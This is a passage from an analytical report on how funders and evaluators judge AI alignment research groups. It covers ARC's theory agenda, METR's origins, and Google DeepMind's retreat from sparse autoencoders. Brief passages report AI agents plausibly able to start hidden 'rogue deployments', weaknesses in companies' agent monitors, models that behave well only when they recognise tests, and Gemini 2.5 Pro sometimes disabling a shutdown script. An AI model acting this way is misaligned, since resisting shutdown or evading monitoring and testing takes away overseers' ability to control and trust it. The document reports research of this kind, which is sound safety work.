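Unlike MIRI, which moved most of its effort out of research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has kept the same aim since Paul Christiano founded it in 2021. It is trying to find a way of aligning AI that developers could adopt now and that would still work on far more capable systems. Its methods have changed, and a team it set up to test AI models left to become METR, a separate nonprofit. A funder who evaluates ARC without counting METR will see a small theory group that is still a long way from its goal, and will miss that ARC started one of the most prominent organisations in AI safety.

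### From what a model knows to why it works

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is by a visitor who had known ARC by its reputation for unusually abstract work. ARC's first major report, in late 2021, posed a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the system may work out that the diamond is gone while the people watching the screen still believe it is there. Training that rewards answers people agree with would teach the system to report that the diamond is safe. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report what it knows.

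The researchers worked mostly on paper. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research* explains that they were unsatisfied with an algorithm if they could think of any plausible way it would eventually break down. This let them consider many ideas quickly, at the risk of missing methods that would work on real neural networks. They expected to continue with such problems until they grew more pessimistic about solving them or ARC was large enough to branch out. That is too vague to be a stopping rule, because it doesn't include any result that would make them more pessimistic.

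By late 2022 ARC had shifted to asking how to explain a neural network's predictions. If people could explain why a network usually predicts a picture of the diamond (because the diamond is there), they might notice when the same picture had another cause. But nobody can prove much about a large neural network, so ARC looked for a kind of explanation weaker than a proof.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates the presumption with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to a million has about a one in 14 chance of being prime. Someone who doesn't know how the two numbers in a pair are related can treat them as independent and multiply their chances, which gives about one in 190, or 5,200 pairs. But if the first number is prime, the second is almost certainly odd and so more likely to be prime.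 This and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent, to 6,900. The true number is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap comes from treating small numbers as no more likely to be prime than large ones.

The same reasoning predicts about 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by one, but there is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. So noticing a connection between the numbers can overturn a heuristic argument. Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that would take in arguments like these, always give a best guess, and revise it when someone supplied a better argument. They listed six properties the program should have and knew of no program that had them all.

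### A standard for measuring progress

For the next few years the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked on such estimates without a clear way to tell whether they were good enough. In *Competing with sampling*, a November 2025 progress report, an ARC researcher acknowledged that the organization had previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

ARC's new benchmark is random sampling, the usual way to find out how often a model fails. A tester runs the model on many random inputs and counts the failures, which works badly when failures are very rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one in a million chance. If the conditions are independent, a tester would need about 10<sup>18</sup> samples to see it happen once. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each chance separately with about three million samples in total, then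 multiply. The danger, as with neighbouring primes, is that the conditions may not be independent. If a hidden plan in the model brought about all three together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, a method that reasons from a short explanation of a network's structure can do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. The first version allowed the explanation to contain the answer. ARC ruled this out by requiring the method to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

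Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the first large result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, in May 2026. Their algorithm starts with the averages, variances and correlations of the inputs and works out layer by layer how the network changes them, without running any inputs through it. It uses a technique from an appendix to the 2022 paper. They proved that, for high accuracy on a network of fixed depth, its running time grows more slowly than sampling's by a factor of the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 units wide, it sometimes beat sampling by a factor of more than 100.

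These networks had random weights, so they had not learned anything. A trained network is harder because it contains structure that somebody has to find, and a dangerous network would be a trained one. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from 2026, the researcher Mike Winer acknowledges that much work remains. The table gives his view of the five parts of the plan.

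| Part of the plan | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimate a network's behaviour without sampling | Works for random networks of a simple type and some other problems |
| Find the structure that training adds, and use it in the estimate | Many half-baked ideas, and no non-trivial problem that ARC fully understands |
| Handle real-world data | Very little work so far, but now a series of bounded technical questions |
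| Decide what behaviour to reward | The most neglected part, with no way to test ideas for years |
| Notice when a good result has the wrong cause (optional) | On the back burner, because nobody has managed to state it mathematically |

The last part is the closest to the original camera problem, so ARC has made the most progress on the tools and the least on the question that led it to look for them. That may be the right order, but it makes the 2026 result only weak evidence that the whole plan will work.

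Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Including other, smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

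### A critic from inside

David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher for just over a year. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, his series of posts from spring 2025, sets out the central challenges and explains why he had become sceptical. The posts cover finding explanations, detecting results with the wrong cause and estimating very low probabilities.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) publicised the series on its blog. One ARC researcher replied that the posts described the plan, the common objections and ARC's usual answers well. In that researcher's personal view, the best case for the agenda was an intermediate goal, such as a well-developed formal framework for heuristic arguments, rather than the full plan or useful by-products.

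Winer later pointed out that much of what ARC now considers central came after Matolcsi's posts. This is a fair reply on low probabilities, where the 2026 algorithm did particularly well, though only on random networks. It is less convincing on the other two subjects, since Winer concedes that ARC does not yet know how to find explanations in trained networks or define a wrong cause. A funder could have learned a lot from Matolcsi's posts, but only because a researcher who left chose to write them.

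### How the testing team became METR

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC's model-testing team, ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, published details of how it had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities. The team, now called METR, dates the announcement that it would leave ARC to 19 September 2023 and its new name to 4 December. It described its time at ARC as an "incubation period".

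METR now investigates AI companies as well as their models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge. Its staff have also spent three weeks at a time testing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, nearly five times the total of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI.

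In May 2026, METR found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic still gave METR extensive access later that year, and a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

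The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

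Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. An evaluator inside a secretive alignment group could ask for the same right.

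### When ARC changed its methods

ARC's move from eliciting knowledge to heuristic arguments is a borderline pivot. ARC kept its aim but took on a new mathematical problem, largely because its researchers kept finding ways their earlier proposals could fail. Adopting sampling as a benchmark in 2025 was an improvement within the same agenda. METR's departure was neither a pivot nor an improvement, since both groups carried on with their work.

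ARC's researchers could see from the start that they had no benchmark, but they took more than two years to choose one. That seems slow, though they may have needed the time to work out what a good estimate would look like. The published record does not show whether Matolcsi's criticism influenced the choice. The separation from METR took less than three months from the announcement to the new name.

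Outsiders could follow ARC's thinking far better than MIRI's undisclosed research, because ARC has published papers, code and candid progress reports. In 2026 it also opened a contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks, so a funder who can't follow the proofs can still see whether somebody beats ARC's algorithm. There is less on record about what the researchers expected to achieve and by when.

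An embedded evaluator could have asked in early 2023 how ARC would recognise a good enough estimate, and could ask similar questions about its agenda now. Christiano calls the agenda a falsifiable bet and thinks there is a significant probability that, if it fails, ARC will find out within six to 12 months, but he does not specify what result would show this. Winer writes that continued failure to find good simple examples of structure would be "a huge red flag", but does not give a date. The evaluator could ask each of them what result would show that the agenda had failed, and by when, and record the answers in a decision log.

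This could also do harm. Researchers with a deadline might choose examples they already know how to solve, and a demand for benchmarks in 2022 might have ended the heuristic work before anyone could explain its purpose. ARC's researchers are used to criticising their own ideas, so an evaluator who only asked sceptical questions would add little.

### Credit for an unplanned success

If a funder had given ARC a five-year grant in 2021 to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, an evaluation against that goal in 2026 would record a failure and leave out METR. An evaluator using outcome harvesting, which starts from what changed, would probably put METR at the top of the list. The second record is clearly more accurate. A funder who wants to know what its money led to should not ignore an organisation that four of the largest AI companies have let examine their internal models.

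But if any good by-product counts in a group's favour, almost any portfolio of grants will look successful. If 40 research groups each have a 5 per cent chance of producing something important by luck, whatever the quality of their research, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent. A lucky group can then claim that its agenda was fruitful, while the others don't mention by-products. Groups also have little reason to list the downsides, such as the time their leaders spent on a side project.

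A funder deciding whether to pay for more of ARC's theoretical work on heuristic arguments should give METR's success almost no weight. METR runs models to see what they do and examines companies' internal evidence, whereas ARC is trying to predict models' behaviour without relying on samples. None of METR's main projects in 2026 seems to depend on ARC's theory.

METR matters more for judging how ARC is run. ARC had said it might branch out, so starting something new was at least partly planned. It took in a team whose work was very different from its own, then let that team leave when it could have kept a promising project under its control. These look like good decisions, but to be confident of that, a funder would need to know what ARC's leaders thought at the time. They deserve credit for foresight if they wrote in 2022 that AI companies would soon need outside testers and that ARC could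 help such a team start, and less credit if they took the team in only because they had room.

### What would have happened without ARC

Without ARC, other people would almost certainly still have tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. The companies had their own reasons to do it, and governments later set up institutes for the purpose. But an independent group might not have had access to GPT-4 as early as ARC's team did. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, which may have helped the team get access. Barnes had worked there too, though, and might have got it without him.

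ARC's share of the credit for METR's work depends heavily on whether a similar group would have started without ARC, as some invented numbers illustrate. METR counts 2023 as its first full year, so by the end of 2026 it will have worked for about four years. Suppose that without ARC there was a 70 per cent chance of a similar group starting one year later and a 30 per cent chance of none starting. ARC would then be responsible for an expected 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 years of METR's work, or nearly half. If the chance of a similar group was 90 per cent, the figure would fall to 1.3 years, or about a third. Even that would be a large contribution from a small theory group, though much less than all of METR's work. The other people who built METR also deserve part of the credit.

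The same question applies to METR's own findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the Anthropic assessment led many people to expect faster progress, but that it was also consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. Without METR, the public might have heard a similar conclusion from the companies, but with less reason to believe it.

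An evaluator can't know what would have happened in 2022 without ARC, but some evidence would narrow the possibilities. Funders' records could show whether Barnes had another offer of funding or hosting. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could say whether they would have given a new, unknown organisation the same access. The evaluator could also compare how long other testing groups founded without a host took to get their first access to an unreleased model. That comparison would be rough, because later groups may have benefited from METR's example.

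Evaluators could ask METR's founders to rate ARC's contribution, as the Australian stroke centre's assessors did with grant recipients. This would be cheaper but less reliable, because the founders may feel grateful to ARC or want to emphasise their independence, and they would be recalling decisions from about four years ago. A funder that supports a side project now could ask the project's leader, before paying out the money, what they would do without it.

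## Google DeepMind's interpretability team and its retreat from sparse autoencoders

Unlike the Alignment Research Center, which went for years without a benchmark, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had several and kept improving its scores on them. But in early 2025 the team found that a much simpler method beat its sparse autoencoders on a practical task. It moved most of its effort to other work, and by the end of the year it had also given up the larger goal behind sparse autoencoders.

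### Naming the parts of a network

Interpretability researchers try to explain why an AI model behaves as it does. The Google DeepMind team specialised in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for explanations inside the model. When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. These hold information about the sentence, but researchers have usually struggled to say what any single number means.

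A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that turns another network's activations into a longer list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Its training penalises rebuilding errors and the use of many entries at once, so nearly all entries are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers hope each nonzero entry will stand for something people can name. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a collection of such tools, one entry seems to respond to online scams and fraudulent emails.

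Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE's entries against, so researchers mostly scored SAEs on how accurately they rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of entries. The Google team spent much of 2024 trying to improve such scores. But an SAE can score well and still miss most of the components it is meant to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading designs, tested on artificial data with known components, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the components.

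### A contest with a simpler method

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), all members of the Google team, reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with a "jailbreak", wording meant to trick a model into complying.

The simple baseline was a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The team compared it with probes that could use only one SAE entry, or a few dozen at most. The team did not expect these to beat the baseline on familiar data, but thought they might on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

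The team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on about 1,000 similar prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and included new jailbreaks. Some were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. In the table, a score of 1 means a probe rated every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and guessing would score 0.5.

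| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Probe on one SAE entry | Could not fit even the training examples well | Worse than the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| Probe on about 20 SAE entries | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the original SAE | About 0.002 below the linear probe | About 0.05 below the linear probe |

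The SAE probes did worst where the team had hoped they would do best. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. An entry that responded to question marks separated the two sets of prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so the SAEs probably contributed to the linear probe's success.

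Smith and colleagues called the results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited known faults in SAEs and other researchers' disappointing attempts to use them to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour. On this combined evidence, the team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, at least for a while. It would consider returning if it found an especially promising direction or if others fixed some of the main faults.

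Some of the supporting evidence that Smith and colleagues describe as "parallel external work" came partly from members of the Google team. One important paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple baselines could match SAEs even at spotting accidental patterns in data. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were on the Google team.

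Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten a linear probe, because there was never a strong reason to think that relying on a few concepts would help with unfamiliar prompts. In his view, the result counted against interpretability on this kind of task, not against SAEs in particular. Nanda, the team's leader, replied that he had changed his mind because of the evidence as a whole, and that his team disagreed about how much weight to give this experiment. Smith and colleagues had already conceded much of Marks's point, writing that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe.

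### Proxy tasks and a two-week limit

During 2025 the team changed its aim as well as its method. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. On 1 December the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which it gave up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. It would instead work on specific problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, using whatever methods worked.

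The team now wants each project to have a "North Star", an important step towards safe AI, and a proxy task that stands in for it and can be measured on today's models. The main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations linked to being tested, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The North Star here is to stop future models from acting differently when people test them, and the proxy task is to stop a current model from doing so. The researchers found the pattern by comparing just two prompts, and SAEs did no better.

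Researchers can also start from curiosity, but only for a period they set in advance. The team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers pause every few days to ask what they have found, then look for a proxy task that would confirm it, ideally with help from someone outside the project. The task can be as simple as predicting that a particular change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. If they can't find a task, they should stop or set one more time limit.

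The team also tries simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they ended the investigation.

Whether a two-week limit saves time depends on how soon researchers can recognise a good idea. Suppose that two of 20 directions are good, and that without a limit a group would spend 26 weeks on each of the 18 bad ones. It would waste 234 weeks for each good direction. Now suppose that with the limit, half the good directions and a tenth of the bad ones look promising enough to continue. The group would keep only one good direction but waste 81 weeks. If only a tenth of the good directions looked promising too, the group would waste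 414 weeks for each good direction it kept, and would be better off without the limit. In MIRI's theoretical work, good directions may have been this hard to recognise early.

SAEs would probably have passed a two-week check, because they soon produced features that people could name. Comparing them with a linear probe was more likely to expose the problem.

### What the team did next

The team did not abandon SAEs completely. Eighteen days after its statement, it released Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. The project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. Much of the work on the release had presumably begun before the statement, but the team also still thought SAEs were useful for finding things in a model that nobody had thought to look for.

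Most of the team's effort has gone elsewhere, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). The team has helped add probes to Gemini's defences against misuse, and it investigates whether suspicious behaviour in a model has an innocent explanation. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes simple AI agents the team has built, which write their own prompts to find differences in behaviour between two models. Several other alignment projects at the company have already used this work.

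In June 2026 the team got another unexpected result. It compared early versions of two Gemini models, given only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, with the finished models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two versions scored about the same on a range of safety tests. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team concludes that supervised fine-tuning is a good stage at which to intervene and plans to work on it. One reader objected that the tests might have missed whatever reinforcement learning changes.

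The team's easiest method, reading a model's reasoning, may not always be available. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises its text over many steps and passes numbers as well as words between them. The researchers estimated the longest chain of calculation the model could carry out without leaving anything readable. The upper limit is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can't interpret what passes between steps, but only 1.1 times if they can. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah say they will work more on models whose reasoning people can no longer monitor.

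### Researchers who still want fuller understanding

That prospect strengthens the case for more ambitious research. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered the Google team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that knowing why a safety method works helps predict when it will stop working, and that people who know only that it works may get no warning. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger.

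Gao also denies that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can switch off everything in a model except the parts they think explain a behaviour, then check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it trained new, simpler models for the purpose, so the comparison overstates its progress. One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a large model contains more detail than anyone can hold in their head.

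Other researchers think the Google team's rules would exclude the most important discoveries. One critic of the team's statement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It also describes a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose members spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern linked to the model's "assistant" character. The team attributes the group's success partly to excellent judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

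SAEs also have cautious defenders. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, which discusses the other negative results, says it is reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious kind of SAE if someone has a promising direction. Subhash Kantamneni, who co-wrote it, later helped develop a different sort of autoencoder at Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents using the method also beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. SAEs had lacked this sort of practical success, though they too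 learn by rebuilding activations.

A bigger challenge to the Google team came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata wrote that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters without an SAE. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) found the work well thought through but noted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

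If Goodfire is correct, the Google team was right to move away from SAEs but gave up too soon on understanding whole networks. A funder should judge these decisions separately, because the comparison with the linear probe was good evidence for the first but weak evidence for the second.

### How quickly the team changed course

The team's change was a pivot because the team replaced its aim as well as its method. It did so partly because experiments had failed and partly because newer models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

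The team announced its decision on SAEs together with the results, so it seems to have acted quickly once it had them. But like the invented group in the first section, it could probably have run a small version of the decisive test months earlier. The experiment needed about 9,000 prompts, a standard classifier and SAEs that the team had released in 2024. The team now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" that year by tracking the accuracy of its SAEs instead of testing them on proxy tasks.

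Outsiders could read about more here than at MIRI, including the failed experiments, the doubts over what they meant and even the disagreement within the team. They still could not tell when the team first thought of the contest, how many people changed projects or which other new directions the team rejected.

### What a separate evaluator could add

The team already does much of what a developmental evaluator would encourage. It checks its work every few days and changes its measures when they stop being useful. It has also questioned its goal, which is double-loop learning. Farquhar and Shah also say that any member of the wider safety team can object to a project and will be heard.

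In its December statement, the team thanks Rohin Shah, an internal critic who leads the wider safety team, for having been right about many of these points "well before we were". This weakens the case for an evaluator, because a respected senior colleague had the right idea and the team still took years to agree. An evaluator with less technical authority might have had even less influence. But Shah had a large team to run, and an evaluator could have turned his general doubts into a question with a deadline. In early 2024, for example, the evaluator might have asked what SAEs should let the team do by the autumn that a linear probe could not, and recorded the answer in a decision log.

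An evaluator could also have collected objections before the experiment. Marks wrote that he had been leaving his thoughts about promising applications in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages". If the team had asked him beforehand what an unfavorable result for SAEs would prove, it might have added a test he considered fair, in which people draw on their understanding of the entries to choose which ones a probe may use.

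On the main question, though, comparing SAEs with a linear probe worked better than interviews or workshops could have. In 2024, most of the team would probably have told an evaluator that SAEs were promising, and a workshop might have made them more confident. Unlike the vote at the Cambodian workshop, the comparison didn't depend on anyone's opinion or seniority, and other researchers could repeat it. An evaluator is more useful for asking why nobody has run an obvious comparison, and what the team will do if its method does worse.

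The team has not tested its new strategy as strictly as it tested SAEs. It believes the pragmatic approach has "already shown itself to be more promising", but it has published no comparison with what the same people would have achieved otherwise. It now has a reputation for pragmatism to protect, as it once had an investment in SAEs. An evaluator could list the research directions the team drops after two weeks and check a year later whether anyone else made them work. If several had succeeded, the two-week limit would be too short.

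No outside funder had paid for a fixed number of SAEs, so the team could change direction without breaking a promise. But Google pays the team's salaries and benefits from probes that protect Gemini. The team says it has a lot of autonomy and denies that it changed course to prove its worth to the company. That may well be true, but a funder would want confirmation from someone Google doesn't employ.

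### When a proxy task misleads

A bad proxy task can make a useless method look good. The team gives the example of a lie detector that detects lies only when a model openly writes that it should lie. It would score perfectly on a test of such cases but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The harmful-request comparison nearly had the same flaw. If nobody had noticed that question marks were associated with harmless prompts, a probe could have scored well on the familiar prompts by treating every question as harmless, and anyone could have evaded it by phrasing a dangerous request as a question.

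The opposite mistake is to drop a good method because it failed at a task it was never suited to. Marks raised this complaint, and a group that changes course quickly is especially prone to the mistake. Nanda's answer was to look at several tasks together, which helps only if the tasks don't share the same flaw. Nearly all the early disappointments came from tasks where researchers already knew what they were looking for, while SAEs seem most useful when researchers don't know.

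The team recommends that researchers regularly attack their own proxy tasks. An outsider with enough technical skill would suit this job better than people who have spent months improving a score. Before the team acts on a result, the outsider could try to build a detector that passes the test without doing what the team wants. They could also ask the method's strongest supporter to name a task on which the method should outperform the alternatives.

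## How funders of alignment research judge groups now

An independent alignment group has to persuade a funder every year or two that it deserves more money, whereas Google pays the salaries of its own interpretability team. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it supported MIRI. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025 and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

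### How four funders decide

At Coefficient Giving, a staff member called the grant investigator does most of the judging. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks what the group wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong and how the group would use grants of different sizes, then makes the case to senior staff. After the grant is paid, the investigator usually checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. Most grantees don't have to write formal reports. When a grant is about to end, a new investigation focuses mainly on what has happened since the last one.

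A grantee can ask to change its plans. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions* tells institutions to raise significant changes with their programme officer, and says the grant documents may then need amending. Under these rules, the invented group from the first section could have written in month 10 to say that agenda A had failed and ask to spend the rest of the money on B. If it had kept quiet, the investigator would probably have found out at the month-12 check-in.

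Some grantees also have to send reports to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which handles part of the money. Coefficient Giving says it typically doesn't see these reports and doesn't use them for renewals, and it encourages grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. This saves researchers time, but it also means that a renewal depends largely on what the group told one investigator in a few conversations.

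Coefficient Giving has been making grants faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after a first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. This speed is understandable if AI transforms the world within a few years, which Coefficient Giving thinks is possible. But a funder that decides quickly may know less about a group when it makes the grant, and then has to learn more about it afterward.

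Of Resolution's $160 million, $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. A funder can check both easily, but neither shows how the research is going, because Resolution could hire everyone it wanted to work on an agenda that had already failed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has the final say but leaves most of the judging to a panel. In its *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, four to twelve "recommenders" read the applications and meet several times. They enter into software how much they would value extra money at each group, and the software simulates how they would divide the budget if they took turns giving to their best remaining option.

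The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) requires a new application for every round, even from groups it has funded before. It also warns that the recommenders change, so the people who read a group's new plan may never have seen the old one. This makes it easy to pivot, because nobody holds the group to an earlier promise. Applicants can also edit an application after submitting it, which should help a group that changes course during the six to eight months a round takes. But the recommenders may not ask why a group dropped its last agenda.

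The recommenders also have very little time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the fund's 2026 round, his fourth. The panel had more than 200 applications, and each recommender was supposed to spend 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer and still felt "starved for time". A recommender in that position is unlikely to read an embedded evaluator's 40-page account of how a group's thinking developed.

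The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, many to individuals. EA Funds, its parent organisation, counts more than 820 since 2017, totalling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000. Most of the fund's managers worked part-time and had other jobs in the field. One manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund paid if the average was high enough. It said little about what became of the money, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field, notes that it had not posted a payout report in a long time.

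In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it and spend its remaining money. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they had more valuable things to do and were tired of the legal complications of unusual grants. They could have handed the name to a new team, but their lead thought the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". That is probably true of other funders too, and it is a problem for groups that change their agendas, because much of the knowledge of why a group changed its mind is lost when a grant-maker leaves, unless somebody has written it down. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why.

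The most formal process of the four belongs to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose Alignment Project has partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for a first application:

1. Is the proposal relevant to the project's research priorities?
2. Is it feasible?
3. Is it innovative?
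4. Is it actionable, with tangible outputs and a way for others to use them?
5. Are the team and the resources it asks for likely to deliver?

AISI received more than 800 applications in the first round, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. Each shortlisted applicant worked on the proposal with a research sponsor from AISI, and a panel that did not include the sponsor then assessed it. Grantees are paid monthly in arrears, provided they report on their milestones. AISI checks their final report to see "whether all agreed outcomes have been met".

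A group with these terms cannot drift from its plan unnoticed. But if the invented group had found in month 10 that its method didn't work, its next payment would still have depended on milestones for that method, and it would presumably have had to renegotiate them first. Short projects limit this problem. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends projects of four to six months, so a group could finish one on A and propose B in its next application. It would still need a programme to apply to, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar one is unlikely in 2026.

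### Betting on rare successes

Most philanthropic funders of alignment research practise "hits-based giving". They expect most grants to achieve little, and hope that a few will achieve enough to justify the rest. This has changed how they review grants. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explains that Open Philanthropy originally meant to publish an in-depth review of every grant, then found that tracking each one closely "isn't very informative". When a grant with a 50 per cent chance of success fails, the funder has not necessarily learned anything about how to give.

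Staff instead began recording three things. An "update" raised or lowered their expectations of a grant. A "lesson" changed their view of how to give money, and they expected most grants not to produce one. "Impact" meant a major milestone that had made the world better or worse, so a published paper or a new member of staff didn't count. At renewal, staff also scored the predictions they had made before the original grant. Coefficient Giving's current description of its process still includes the six-monthly check-ins but not the scores.

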